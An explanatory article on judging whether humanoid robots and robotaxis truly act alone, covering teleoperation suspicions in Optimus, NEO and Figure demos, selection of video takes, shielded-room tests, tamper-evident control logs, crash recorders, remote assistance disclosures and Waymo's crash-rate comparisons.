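A viewer's impression that someone is steering a robot is weak evidence that someone is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that viewers think a person is controlling 60% of person-controlled robots and 50% of programmed ones. If half of all demonstrations have an operator, a viewer's impression that there is one raises the probability from 50% to only about 55%.

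The Italian Institute of Technology's account of the study, *Human-like features in robot behaviour*, limits the result to this specific task. Viewers might do better with a walking, grasping humanoid, which gives them far more to observe than the timing of a button press.

Observers could also be misled about whether a robot is acting alone. *Embodied artificial agents for understanding human social cognition* reviews earlier experiments by Wykowska and colleagues in which a robot pointed or looked at an image on a screen. In one condition, the robot moved after a fixed delay. In the other, the delay came from an experimenter pressing a key in another room, or from a recording of a person's key presses. *Autistic traits and sensitivity to human-like features of robot behavior* (2015) found that people can detect human-like behaviour from very subtle cues without knowing what the difference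 is.

But in the version with recorded key presses, people who correctly sensed human timing would have been wrong to infer that someone was operating the robot. Controllers trained on teleoperated demonstrations pose the same problem, because they may also reproduce an operator's pauses and habits.

*A Non-Verbal Turing Test* examined what makes people believe that a human operator is in control. Participants interacted with a virtual character that followed their gaze between zero and six times out of six, and judged whether another person or a computer controlled it. A confederate posed as the other person, and the experimenters varied whether they described this supposed partner as naive, cooperative or competitive. The computer was always in control, so the experimenters could test how far people's beliefs depended on the character's behaviour and on what they had been told about the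 partner.

The audience at a public demonstration is influenced both by watching the robot and by hearing the company's description of it, and it may be hard to tell afterwards which of the two created an impression. *A study of interactive robot architecture through the practical implementation* asked people whether they felt that someone was operating a talking android, but its design couldn't separate the effect of the android's words from that of its gestures.

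### Optimus: a gesture with several explanations

In December 2025, Tesla held an event in Miami called Autonomy Visualized, where one of its Optimus humanoids handed out water bottles. A video on Reddit shows the robot knocking some bottles off a table, raising both hands towards its head and falling backwards. Some viewers concluded that a remote operator had taken off a virtual-reality headset and the robot had copied the movement. Tesla did not immediately respond to questions, and the cause of the fall was still unknown at the time of reporting (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Tesla promotes Optimus as its next big breakthrough*).

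Tesla's history makes the headset explanation plausible. At a party in 2024, its employees remotely oversaw many of the robots' interactions with guests, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Musk counters Tesla bot blowback with video asserting progress* (2024). At least one robot told guests that a person was assisting it.

But Tesla has also trained its robots using workers in headsets. If some training recordings ended with a worker removing the headset, and nobody cut that part out, a controller could have learned the gesture and produced it without an operator. The robot may also have thrown up its arms as it lost its balance. The video doesn't show which of these happened. Elon Musk's statements that Optimus had performed martial arts without teleoperation don't show it either, because they were about other demonstrations.

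### NEO: a capable body with a person steering

1X launched its household robot NEO in October 2025, calling it the "first consumer-ready humanoid robot designed to transform life at home". AFP reported in The Standard in June 2026 that a person off to the side had been steering it. AFP describes the launch in a single sentence, so its report doesn't establish that a person controlled every scene.

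Teleoperated chores are still evidence about the hardware. If a person can fold a shirt with NEO's hands, the hands are good enough for the task, and the remaining work is to train a controller that can do it. Crowe, in *Teleop, not autonomy, is the path for 1X's NEO humanoid*, praises the robot's manipulation and teleoperation but sees a major gap between them and the autonomous robot that 1X had promised for 2026. The dispute over NEO is therefore mainly about what its marketing led people to expect.

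### Figure: days of footage and one man's word

Figure AI's livestream in May 2026 gave viewers much more to examine. Money.bg's *Хуманоидни роботи вече са на пълно работно време в склад* says the livestream was prompted by a public challenge from Scott Walter of the investment fund RoboStrategy, who said humanoids would have limited use until they could work a full eight-hour shift at human speed. Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock, replied that his robots already did this daily and promised a livestream for the next day.

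The robots turned packages on a conveyor belt so that the barcodes faced down. They handled 230 in the first ten minutes, or one every 2.6 seconds, but one robot let a box through the wrong way round. TechRepublic's *Figure Humanoid Robots Sort Packages Non-Stop in 24/7 Demo* reports that Adcock still claimed "zero failures" for the first day. He presumably meant that the robots had never stopped working. He later told Bloomberg in an interview that turning 90% of packages correctly was a goal, so the company's total of nearly 60,000 packages in about 50 hours measures speed more than success.

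IEEE RAS's *Robots in Society, Business and Culture* (2026) reports that many comments on the stream suggested people were secretly controlling the robots. One reason was a hand gesture that looked human. Adcock told Bloomberg that there was "absolutely no teleoperation" and that the software ran entirely on the robots. He said that a robot raises its left hand out of the way every time it turns left for packages, according to The Star's *Robotics CEO vows no intervention in humanoids' viral trial run* (2026).

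Anyone with the footage can test Adcock's claim about the hand by checking whether it rises on every left turn. If it does, a learned habit would explain the gesture well, though an operator trying to keep the arm clear might also raise it every time. If the hand rises only sometimes, Adcock's explanation is wrong, but the robots could still be autonomous.

The length of the stream doesn't rule out operators either, since they could work in shifts. The robots' speed is better evidence that they acted alone. In a ten-hour contest, a person sorted 12,924 packages and the robots 12,732, according to CzechCrunch's *Rozjel už čtyři miliardové firmy*. Teleoperation is usually much slower than working by hand, so this result makes continuous remote control less likely. Operators could still have taken over occasionally for awkward packages, which would hardly change the average speed.

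The stream is thus good evidence that the robots could keep up this pace for days, but the claim that no operators were involved depends on Adcock's word. Some reports repeated the claim without attribution. Money.bg opens by stating as fact that there was no human intervention, and TechRepublic describes the sorting as autonomous without attributing this to Figure. These reports add no evidence if they all rely on Figure.

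### Delay and other proposed signs

Viewers often look for a delay between the operator's movement and the robot's. But if the operator is out of sight, they can only see how long the robot takes to respond to an event, such as a cup starting to slide.

A steered robot's response time is the operator's reaction time, roughly a quarter of a second, plus the delay in the equipment. Unitree claims a minimum delay of 80 ms for full-body teleoperation and about 100 ms in its standard mode, though UA.News notes that the company hasn't disclosed how it measured this. If the 80 ms figure is right, a steered robot could respond in about 330 ms. A learned controller may take just as long, because it has to process camera images and may finish a short sequence of movements before using new images. Even if a video shows the operator, an 80 ms lag between the operator's movements and the robot's lasts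 only two or three frames at ordinary frame rates.

An unusually fast response is better evidence that a robot acts alone than a slow one. If a robot reliably tightens its grip 100 ms after an unexpected tug, no operator could have seen the tug and reacted in time. But simple grip software might have made that correction while a person controlled everything else.

Irregular movement is weak evidence of an operator. Engineers told AFP that controllers based on current AI models don't always behave the same way twice. Exact repetition suggests a recording or a fixed program. Seeing someone beside the robot with a headset and hand controllers is strong evidence that a person is controlling it, but seeing no one doesn't show that the robot acts alone, since the operator may be in another room.

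Watching a robot gives only weak signs of whether it acts alone, so a viewer's conclusion depends heavily on how common remote operators are. Chris Matthieu of RealSense, which makes cameras for robots, told AFP that most humanoids people see are either teleoperated or limited to very specific paths and chores. This is one supplier's impression rather than a count, but it is a reason not to assume autonomy by default.

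### The best of ten takes

A video can also mislead without any operator, because the company decides which attempt to publish. If a controller succeeds with probability $p$ and the team films $k$ independent takes, the chance of at least one clean take is

$$1 - (1-p)^k.$$

If a team films ten takes, a controller that succeeds 20% of the time produces at least one clean take with probability $1 - 0.8^{10} \approx 0.89$. For a controller that succeeds 90% of the time, the probability is almost exactly 1. The better controller is therefore only about 1.1 times as likely to produce a clean video. If the team had announced a single take in advance, the better controller would have been 4.5 times as likely to succeed (0.9 against 0.2).

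Selecting successful takes is much more effective when the film can be cut. Crowe notes that nobody has shown a humanoid doing the laundry from start to finish, and lists seven stages: emptying pockets, treating stains, sorting, washing, drying, folding and putting the clothes away. Suppose a robot succeeds at each stage 20% of the time. Filming the stages separately takes 35 attempts on average, but filming all seven in a single shot takes $5^7$, or 78,125. If the robot succeeds at each stage 90% of the time, a single shot takes about two attempts. An unbroken film of a long task is therefore good evidence that whatever controlled the robot was reliable, but the controller could have been a person.

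Selection affects videos of failures too. People shared the Optimus clip because the robot fell over, and the clip doesn't show how many bottles the robots at the event had handed out without trouble.

### Tests that can rule out an operator

A useful test creates conditions in which one of the possible explanations would lead to failure.

| Test | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
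| Unbroken footage of the whole scene, with a clock in view | Joined takes, hidden repairs, speeded-up video | Many unseen attempts, an operator |
| Live run announced in advance | Choosing the best take afterwards | An operator |
| Task chosen by the observer on the spot | A recording or routine made for that task | An operator |
| Disturbance, such as moving the cup | Replayed motion that ignores the scene | An operator, or a program that tracks the cup |
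| Disconnected radio links | Remote steering and remote commands | Replayed motion, signals from people nearby |

Observers tend to choose the wrong tasks. Karol Hausman, a co-founder of the robotics company Physical Intelligence, says in Understanding AI's *Why humanoid robots won't catch up* that people, himself included, are bad at judging which robot feats are impressive. A robot can perform acrobatics few people could manage and still struggle to pick up a drink can. An observer would learn more from a small change to an ordinary task, such as a taller cup or a tray on the other side of the table, than from a backflip.

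According to CzechCrunch, Figure tested its robots in 30 unfamiliar homes around San Francisco, and they completed tasks at the first attempt 56% of the time. Replayed motion would be of little use in a home where the furniture and toys are in new places. But the company ran the test itself, and a human operator could easily handle an unfamiliar room. If the radio link is still on, success at a surprise task can even be a reason to suspect an operator, since people handle surprises much better than most controllers do.

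Disturbing the task, for example by moving a cup, doesn't rule out remote control, because an operator watching through the robot's cameras would see the cup move. Observers can rule out both replay and remote control by cutting off the robot's outside communication before they choose the task, so that nobody can load a suitable recording or steer the robot.

The disconnection has to be complete, or the result will be as doubtful as those from von Osten's small blinders. Switching off Wi-Fi isn't enough, because the robot might also have a cellular modem. A shielded room, whose metal lining blocks radio signals, is more convincing. If the controller runs on a separate computer, that computer has to be in the room too. Figure's robots should pass easily if Adcock is right that their software runs on board. At their usual pace of about three seconds per package, a ten-minute test would cover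 about 200 packages.

A robot might fail in the shielded room for some reason other than losing its radio link, such as poor lighting. Pfungst dealt with a similar problem by leaving the blinders on when he stepped into view. Evaluators could likewise keep the robot in the room throughout and switch a radio relay through the wall on and off in random order. If the robot succeeds in 18 of 20 runs with the relay on and 17 of 20 with it off, it evidently doesn't need outside help for this task. If it succeeds in 18 with the relay on but only 3 with it off, it depends on something outside the room, which could be a remote computer rather than a person.

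Company staff should leave before the observer chooses the task, because a robot's cameras and microphones could pick up signals from them, as the horse Clever Hans apparently did from his keeper. The observer can then give the instruction aloud or hold up a card.

Someone still needs a way to stop the robot in an emergency, but even a stop button can carry information. Hans could give any number as long as he got a signal to stop tapping. Similarly, if a robot arm moved slowly past five cups, a well-timed stop could choose one of them. The observer should therefore hold the only button, connect it by cable, and end the run and record it as a failure if anyone presses it.

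## Records of who was in control

An evaluator can put a robot in a shielded room for ten minutes, but can't do the same with a robotaxi carrying passengers across a city. For machines in everyday use, the evidence that they work alone is a record of when people intervened. Road vehicles are the best-documented case because regulators require companies to report on them and courts examine their crashes.

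### Takeover, remote driving and remote advice

In a takeover, a person at the machine's controls replaces the learned controller, as when a test driver grabs the steering wheel. In remote driving, a person somewhere else steers, brakes or accelerates over a radio link. In remote advice, which companies call remote assistance, a person answers a question or suggests a path, and the vehicle's software determines whether and how to use that input.

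Companies stress the difference between driving and advising. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless lorries, told US Senator Edward Markey that its staff only give information, as a dispatcher does for a human driver. The comparison is partly fair, since a driver who hears about a closed road over the radio is still driving. But if the lorry would have stayed at the roadblock until someone answered, that person made a decision the task required. Advice that changes what the machine does is therefore an intervention, even if the person giving it doesn't operate the controls.

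Suppose a fleet of delivery robots attempts 100 tasks and completes 92, 17 of them with help. Of those 17, four involve a takeover, three remote driving and ten only remote advice.

| What counts as help | Tasks completed without it |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the assisted rate) | 92% |
| Takeovers | 88% |
| Takeovers and remote driving | 85% |
| Takeovers, remote driving and remote advice (the autonomous success rate) | 75% |

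A company could truthfully publish any of these figures. It could also leave out the 17 assisted tasks and report 75 successes in 83, or 90%, but this would remove many of the hardest tasks from the total.

Some of the 17 tasks might have succeeded without help, so if help never causes a task to fail, the unaided success rate is between 75% and 92%. Evaluators could measure the unaided rate by withholding help, which is acceptable for a robot carrying a cup but not for a lorry on a motorway.

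### What a control log needs

A robotaxi's brakes can receive commands from a learned controller, a hand-written safety rule, a person in the car or a remote operator. Trained models typically recognise objects and predict their movements, while hand-written code enforces fixed limits. If a hand-written emergency braking rule prevents a collision, the car has avoided it without human intervention, but the learned controller did not prevent it. A control log therefore has to record the source of each command.

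To show who was in control, a log should record commands at the actuator, the motor or brake that carries them out. A log written earlier in the chain would contain the controller's command even when something else overrode it.

Actuator records alone don't show whether a car received remote advice. Suppose a robotaxi stops behind a parked van at 14:02:10 and requests help at 14:02:14. A remote adviser draws a path around the van at 14:02:21, and the car follows it. The car's own software issued every steering command, so the actuator record looks the same as one from an unaided trip. The log also has to keep the car's request, the images the adviser saw, the adviser's response, and the car's plan before and after it.

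The records need accurate times because many disputes depend on the order and timing of events. If the software hands over control half a second before a crash, the driver has no time to react, but five seconds might be enough. The vehicle and the remote station need synchronized clocks, as a robot and an outside instrument do, and neither the company nor the driver should be able to reset them.

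To show that nobody has removed an entry, the log can chain its entries together with hashes, the short strings that ManipulationNet uses to protect its videos. The hash of entry $i$ depends on its content $r_i$ and on the previous hash:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1}, r_i).$$

If someone changes or deletes an entry in a hash-chained log, the later hashes no longer match. The company could still recalculate the whole chain or cut off its end, so the vehicle should regularly send the latest hash to an outside party. If it does so every minute, at most the last minute of entries can be changed undetected. Investigators can't use hashes to find commands that the software never logged, but they can compare the log with data from a separate steering sensor. A wheel that turned without a logged command suggests that an entry is missing.

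Someone other than the developer should hold a copy of the log, because even a perfect log is of little use to an injured person if the developer can refuse to hand it over or deny having it.

### The recorder in UN Regulation 157

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) requires part of such a log. It applies to automated lane keeping systems, which steer a car and control its speed for long periods at up to 130 km/h. Drivers can activate them only on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic.

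Each car must have a data storage system for automated driving, which records specified events (the regulation calls them "occurrences") to establish how the driver and the driving system interacted. Three kinds of interaction are central to working out who was driving: the driver activates the driving system, the system prompts the driver to take over (a transition demand), or the driver overrides the system by using a control that has priority over it. If the driver ignores a transition demand, the car carries out a minimum-risk manoeuvre, such as coming to a stop. The recorded events also include aborted lane changes, according to UN meeting reports collected by GlobalAutoRegs.

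A list of events can show whether the system was on when the car crashed, but it can't resolve every question about control. The driver and the system may share the driving, as when the driver presses the accelerator while the system keeps steering. The recorder's definition also covers only the system and the human driver, so it excludes advice from a remote employee.

The regulation doesn't require the recorder to store the car's location. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the car industry's representative told a UN working party that there were no common rules on who could obtain the data or how. The working party had agreed that the data could help to decide liability, but that this wasn't the recorder's main purpose.

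A separate crash recorder, required by UN Regulation 160, stores physical details such as the change in speed on impact. The regulation, published on EUR-Lex, the European Union's legal database, excludes location, driver information, and the date and time from the recorded data. Investigators therefore have to use the crash itself to match the two records.

A broader UN regulation for automated driving systems, not yet in force, requires manufacturers to monitor their vehicles' performance continuously and to install a recorder for safety-relevant data, as UN News (2026) reported when the rules were adopted in June. The United Nations (2026) received the draft on 28 July, and it counts as adopted unless enough member countries object within six months of being notified. One drafting proposal, also listed by GlobalAutoRegs, would require images from seven seconds before a triggering event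 to seven seconds after it. Those images would help reconstruct a crash, but they could easily miss a remote adviser's answer given half a minute earlier.

### Cruise and Tesla: custody of the evidence

On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a woman and knocked her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, which was owned by General Motors. The car ran over her and stopped. It didn't detect her underneath, then tried to pull over and dragged her more than 20 feet (6 metres), according to prosecutors quoted by Local News Matters (2024).

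Cruise's initial report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, left out the dragging. *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, describes the resulting charge as providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence the investigation. Cruise agreed to pay \$500,000 under a deferred prosecution agreement, which lets a company avoid trial if it meets certain conditions. Officials gave Cruise credit for a prompt internal investigation and its offer to cooperate, according to *Driverless car company admits to lying about pedestrian crash, but escapes prosecution* from Courthouse News.

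Nobody disputed that the car had been driving itself, but the company's account of what the car did was faulty. NHTSA would have depended less on that account if it had received the car's recordings directly. A bare list of events might not have been enough, because a car that hasn't detected a person underneath it could log the second movement as an ordinary attempt to pull over. Camera images or a witness would still have been needed to show the dragging.

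The parties in *Benavides v. Tesla* disputed whether the data existed. The case concerned a fatal crash in Florida in April 2019 involving a Tesla Model S and Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system. According to Electrek (2025), whose account is openly hostile to Tesla but draws on the trial transcript, the car packed sensor video, internal network messages and crash-recorder data into one file, sent it to Tesla and deleted its own copy within about three minutes of the crash. PC Gamer's *Tesla claimed to have lost key evidence in wrongful death suit* adds that uploading the data and then marking the local copy for deletion was standard practice at the time.

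Tesla told the survivor and the dead woman's family that it didn't have the data. A hacker working with their lawyers then found the data on a chip from the car, and Tesla later said in court that the data had been on its servers all along, according to The Spokesman-Review. Tesla's lawyer described its handling of the data as "clumsy" and denied that it was intentional.

Although the driver had admitted to being distracted, a jury in Miami held Tesla liable in August 2025 for \$42.5 million in compensatory damages and \$200 million in punitive damages (Insurance Journal, *Digging Into Tesla's Liability in Crash Case*, 2025). Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) discusses the missing data alongside the punitive award, but we can't tell from the verdict alone how much the missing data influenced the jury.

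The plaintiffs were lucky, because a deleted file survives on a chip only until something overwrites it. If the car had sent a hash of the file to an outside party, Tesla could not credibly have claimed that the file never existed, though the plaintiffs would still have needed a right to obtain the file itself.

### Why California stopped counting disengagements

California used to require companies that tested self-driving cars to report disengagements, the occasions when the automated mode switched off or a test driver switched it off. People often compared companies by miles driven per disengagement.

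The counts mixed dangerous failures with trivial events. In its reasons for changing the rules, California's Department of Motor Vehicles explains that companies had to report every deactivation, including routine and precautionary ones. Suppose company A has 50 disengagements in 100,000 miles, two of which prevented a crash, while company B has ten in the same distance, five of which prevented a crash. A's record looks five times worse, although B's drivers had to prevent more crashes. B could lower its count further by telling its drivers to wait longer before taking over, which would make the tests more dangerous.

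Companies also chose where to test, and quiet suburban streets produce fewer difficult situations than a city centre. The disengagement reports didn't cover vehicles operating under deployment permits, as the California DMV notes, so they left out services that had moved beyond testing. Remote advice also didn't count as a disengagement if the automated mode stayed on.

California adopted new rules on 28 April 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles adopted autonomous vehicle regulations* (2026). Companies no longer report every disengagement. They must now report a test driver's takeover only if it responds to a malfunction or degradation that prevents the system from reliably doing its part of the driving.

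Depending on the permit, companies must also report collisions, stranded vehicles, miles driven and traffic violations, according to Inside Global Tech's summary of the rules. Since 1 July 2026, police officers have been able to issue a notice when they see an apparent traffic violation by a self-driving car, and the company has 72 hours to respond. These notices are more independent than disengagement counts because they come from outside the company.

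The new definition removes much of the noise but leaves more to companies' judgment. If a learned controller misjudges a gap in traffic and the test driver brakes, every sensor and computer may still have worked normally. A company might then decide there was no malfunction to report, even if the driver prevented a crash.

### Remote staff

Much of the public information about remote staff comes from letters that Markey requested from seven companies in February 2026. Their answers show that the companies use "remote assistance" to describe quite different powers.

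| Company | What remote staff can do |
|---|---|
| Aurora | Give information and advice |
| May Mobility | Suggest driving choices or approve those the vehicle proposes |
| Zoox | Assess the scene and suggest a path |
| Waymo | Give advice and suggest paths; a US team could prompt a stopped car to creep off a fast road at 2 mph |
| Tesla | Give advice, change the path and, as a last resort, drive the car at up to 10 mph |

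Waymo told the senator that it had never used its 2 mph tool outside training. Tesla said that operators could take direct control only when a car was stationary or moving at 2 mph or less, and only after other options had failed.

All seven companies refused to disclose how often remote staff intervene, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). Waymo called the figure a trade secret and argued that the number of requests would be misleading anyway, because its cars resolve the vast majority before anyone answers. That objection is a good one, but it doesn't apply to the number of trips on which a remote worker's answer changed what the car did, which Waymo also didn't provide.

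Staffing levels put a rough upper limit on how much remote help the cars can receive. Waymo (2026) reported about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles providing more than 400,000 rides a week. Seventy people on duty around the clock supply 11,760 hours a week, or less than 1.8 minutes per ride, so the assistants can't be driving the cars continuously. But if each answer takes ten seconds, they could give about ten per ride, so the figures are compatible with anything from very little help to a great deal.

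Aurora says it links each session to the assistant involved and starts recording when that person opens the software. Waymo says it logs every interaction in its own databases. In 2025, Waymo had the certification company TÜV SÜD audit its programme, including whether its staff's work counted as advice rather than driving. Such an audit gives outside evidence about procedures, but outsiders still can't check whether a particular trip involved help.

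Every company also assured the senator that its software would reject dangerous advice. Markey's office disputes this in its report, citing a case investigated by the National Transportation Safety Board in which a Waymo car relied on incorrect information from a remote assistant and passed a school bus with its stop sign extended. Although one case doesn't show how often this happens, it shows that help can turn a safe outcome into a violation. An assisted success rate would hide such violations if it recorded only whether the car reached its destination.

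The inquiry covered only road vehicles, so it produced no comparable figures for household robots such as 1X's NEO. AFP reported that a person steered NEO at its launch. A buyer would need to know how many chores NEO finishes and how many of those it finishes without a remote operator.

### Crash rates and insurance claims

Evaluators can also judge a robotaxi company by its crashes. Waymo compares its crash record with that of human drivers in the same areas. By June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no driver inside.

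| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

The cars could call on remote staff throughout, so these rates are evidence that the whole service, including its staff, is safe, but they don't show that the software works alone.

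The crash counts are fairly independent of Waymo. The company writes the reports, but it is legally required to send them to NHTSA, and a crash that injures someone or sets off an airbag often leaves other witnesses and a police record. These checks can fail, since Cruise filed a false report despite its legal duty. The mileage is Waymo's own figure, but the company would have to overstate it more than fivefold to show an 82% reduction if there were no real reduction.

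The human baseline comes from police and state traffic records. Waymo's researchers weighted it toward the parts of each city where Waymo's cars drive most. For injuries, they also assumed that 32% of human crashes are never reported to the police. Without that assumption, the human injury rate would be about 2.6 per million miles and the reduction about 74%. The airbag comparison is the easiest of the three to trust because it has no correction for unreported crashes and doesn't depend on anyone judging whether a person was hurt.

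The serious-injury figure rests on few crashes. A 95% reduction, or 55 fewer crashes, implies that Waymo had about three where human drivers would have had about 58. Chance could easily have made Waymo's count one or six, but either would still be far below 58. Results for single cities are less certain. Waymo reports a 100% reduction in Atlanta, where its cars had no serious-injury crashes in 8.6 million miles, but by the 3/n rule the true rate could be as high as 0.35 per million miles, above the human rate of 0.22.

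*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) is a peer-reviewed earlier version of the comparison, covering 56.7 million miles. Waymo publishes the data behind its current figures, so other researchers can repeat the calculation with different assumptions. The baseline includes all human drivers, and researchers can't easily limit it to sober ones because nobody records how many miles sober people drive.

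A study by the insurer Swiss Re, with Waymo, uses a stricter baseline of people driving the latest generation of cars, which usually have better safety features. It compares third-party insurance claims, which are demands for payment by other people involved in a crash. Those people have a financial reason to file a claim even if nobody called the police, so the study avoids the main weakness of police records. It is a useful second check on the human baseline, but it isn't an independent check on Waymo, because Waymo took part. For an independent check, an insurer would have to run the comparison itself and get the mileage from someone other than Waymo.
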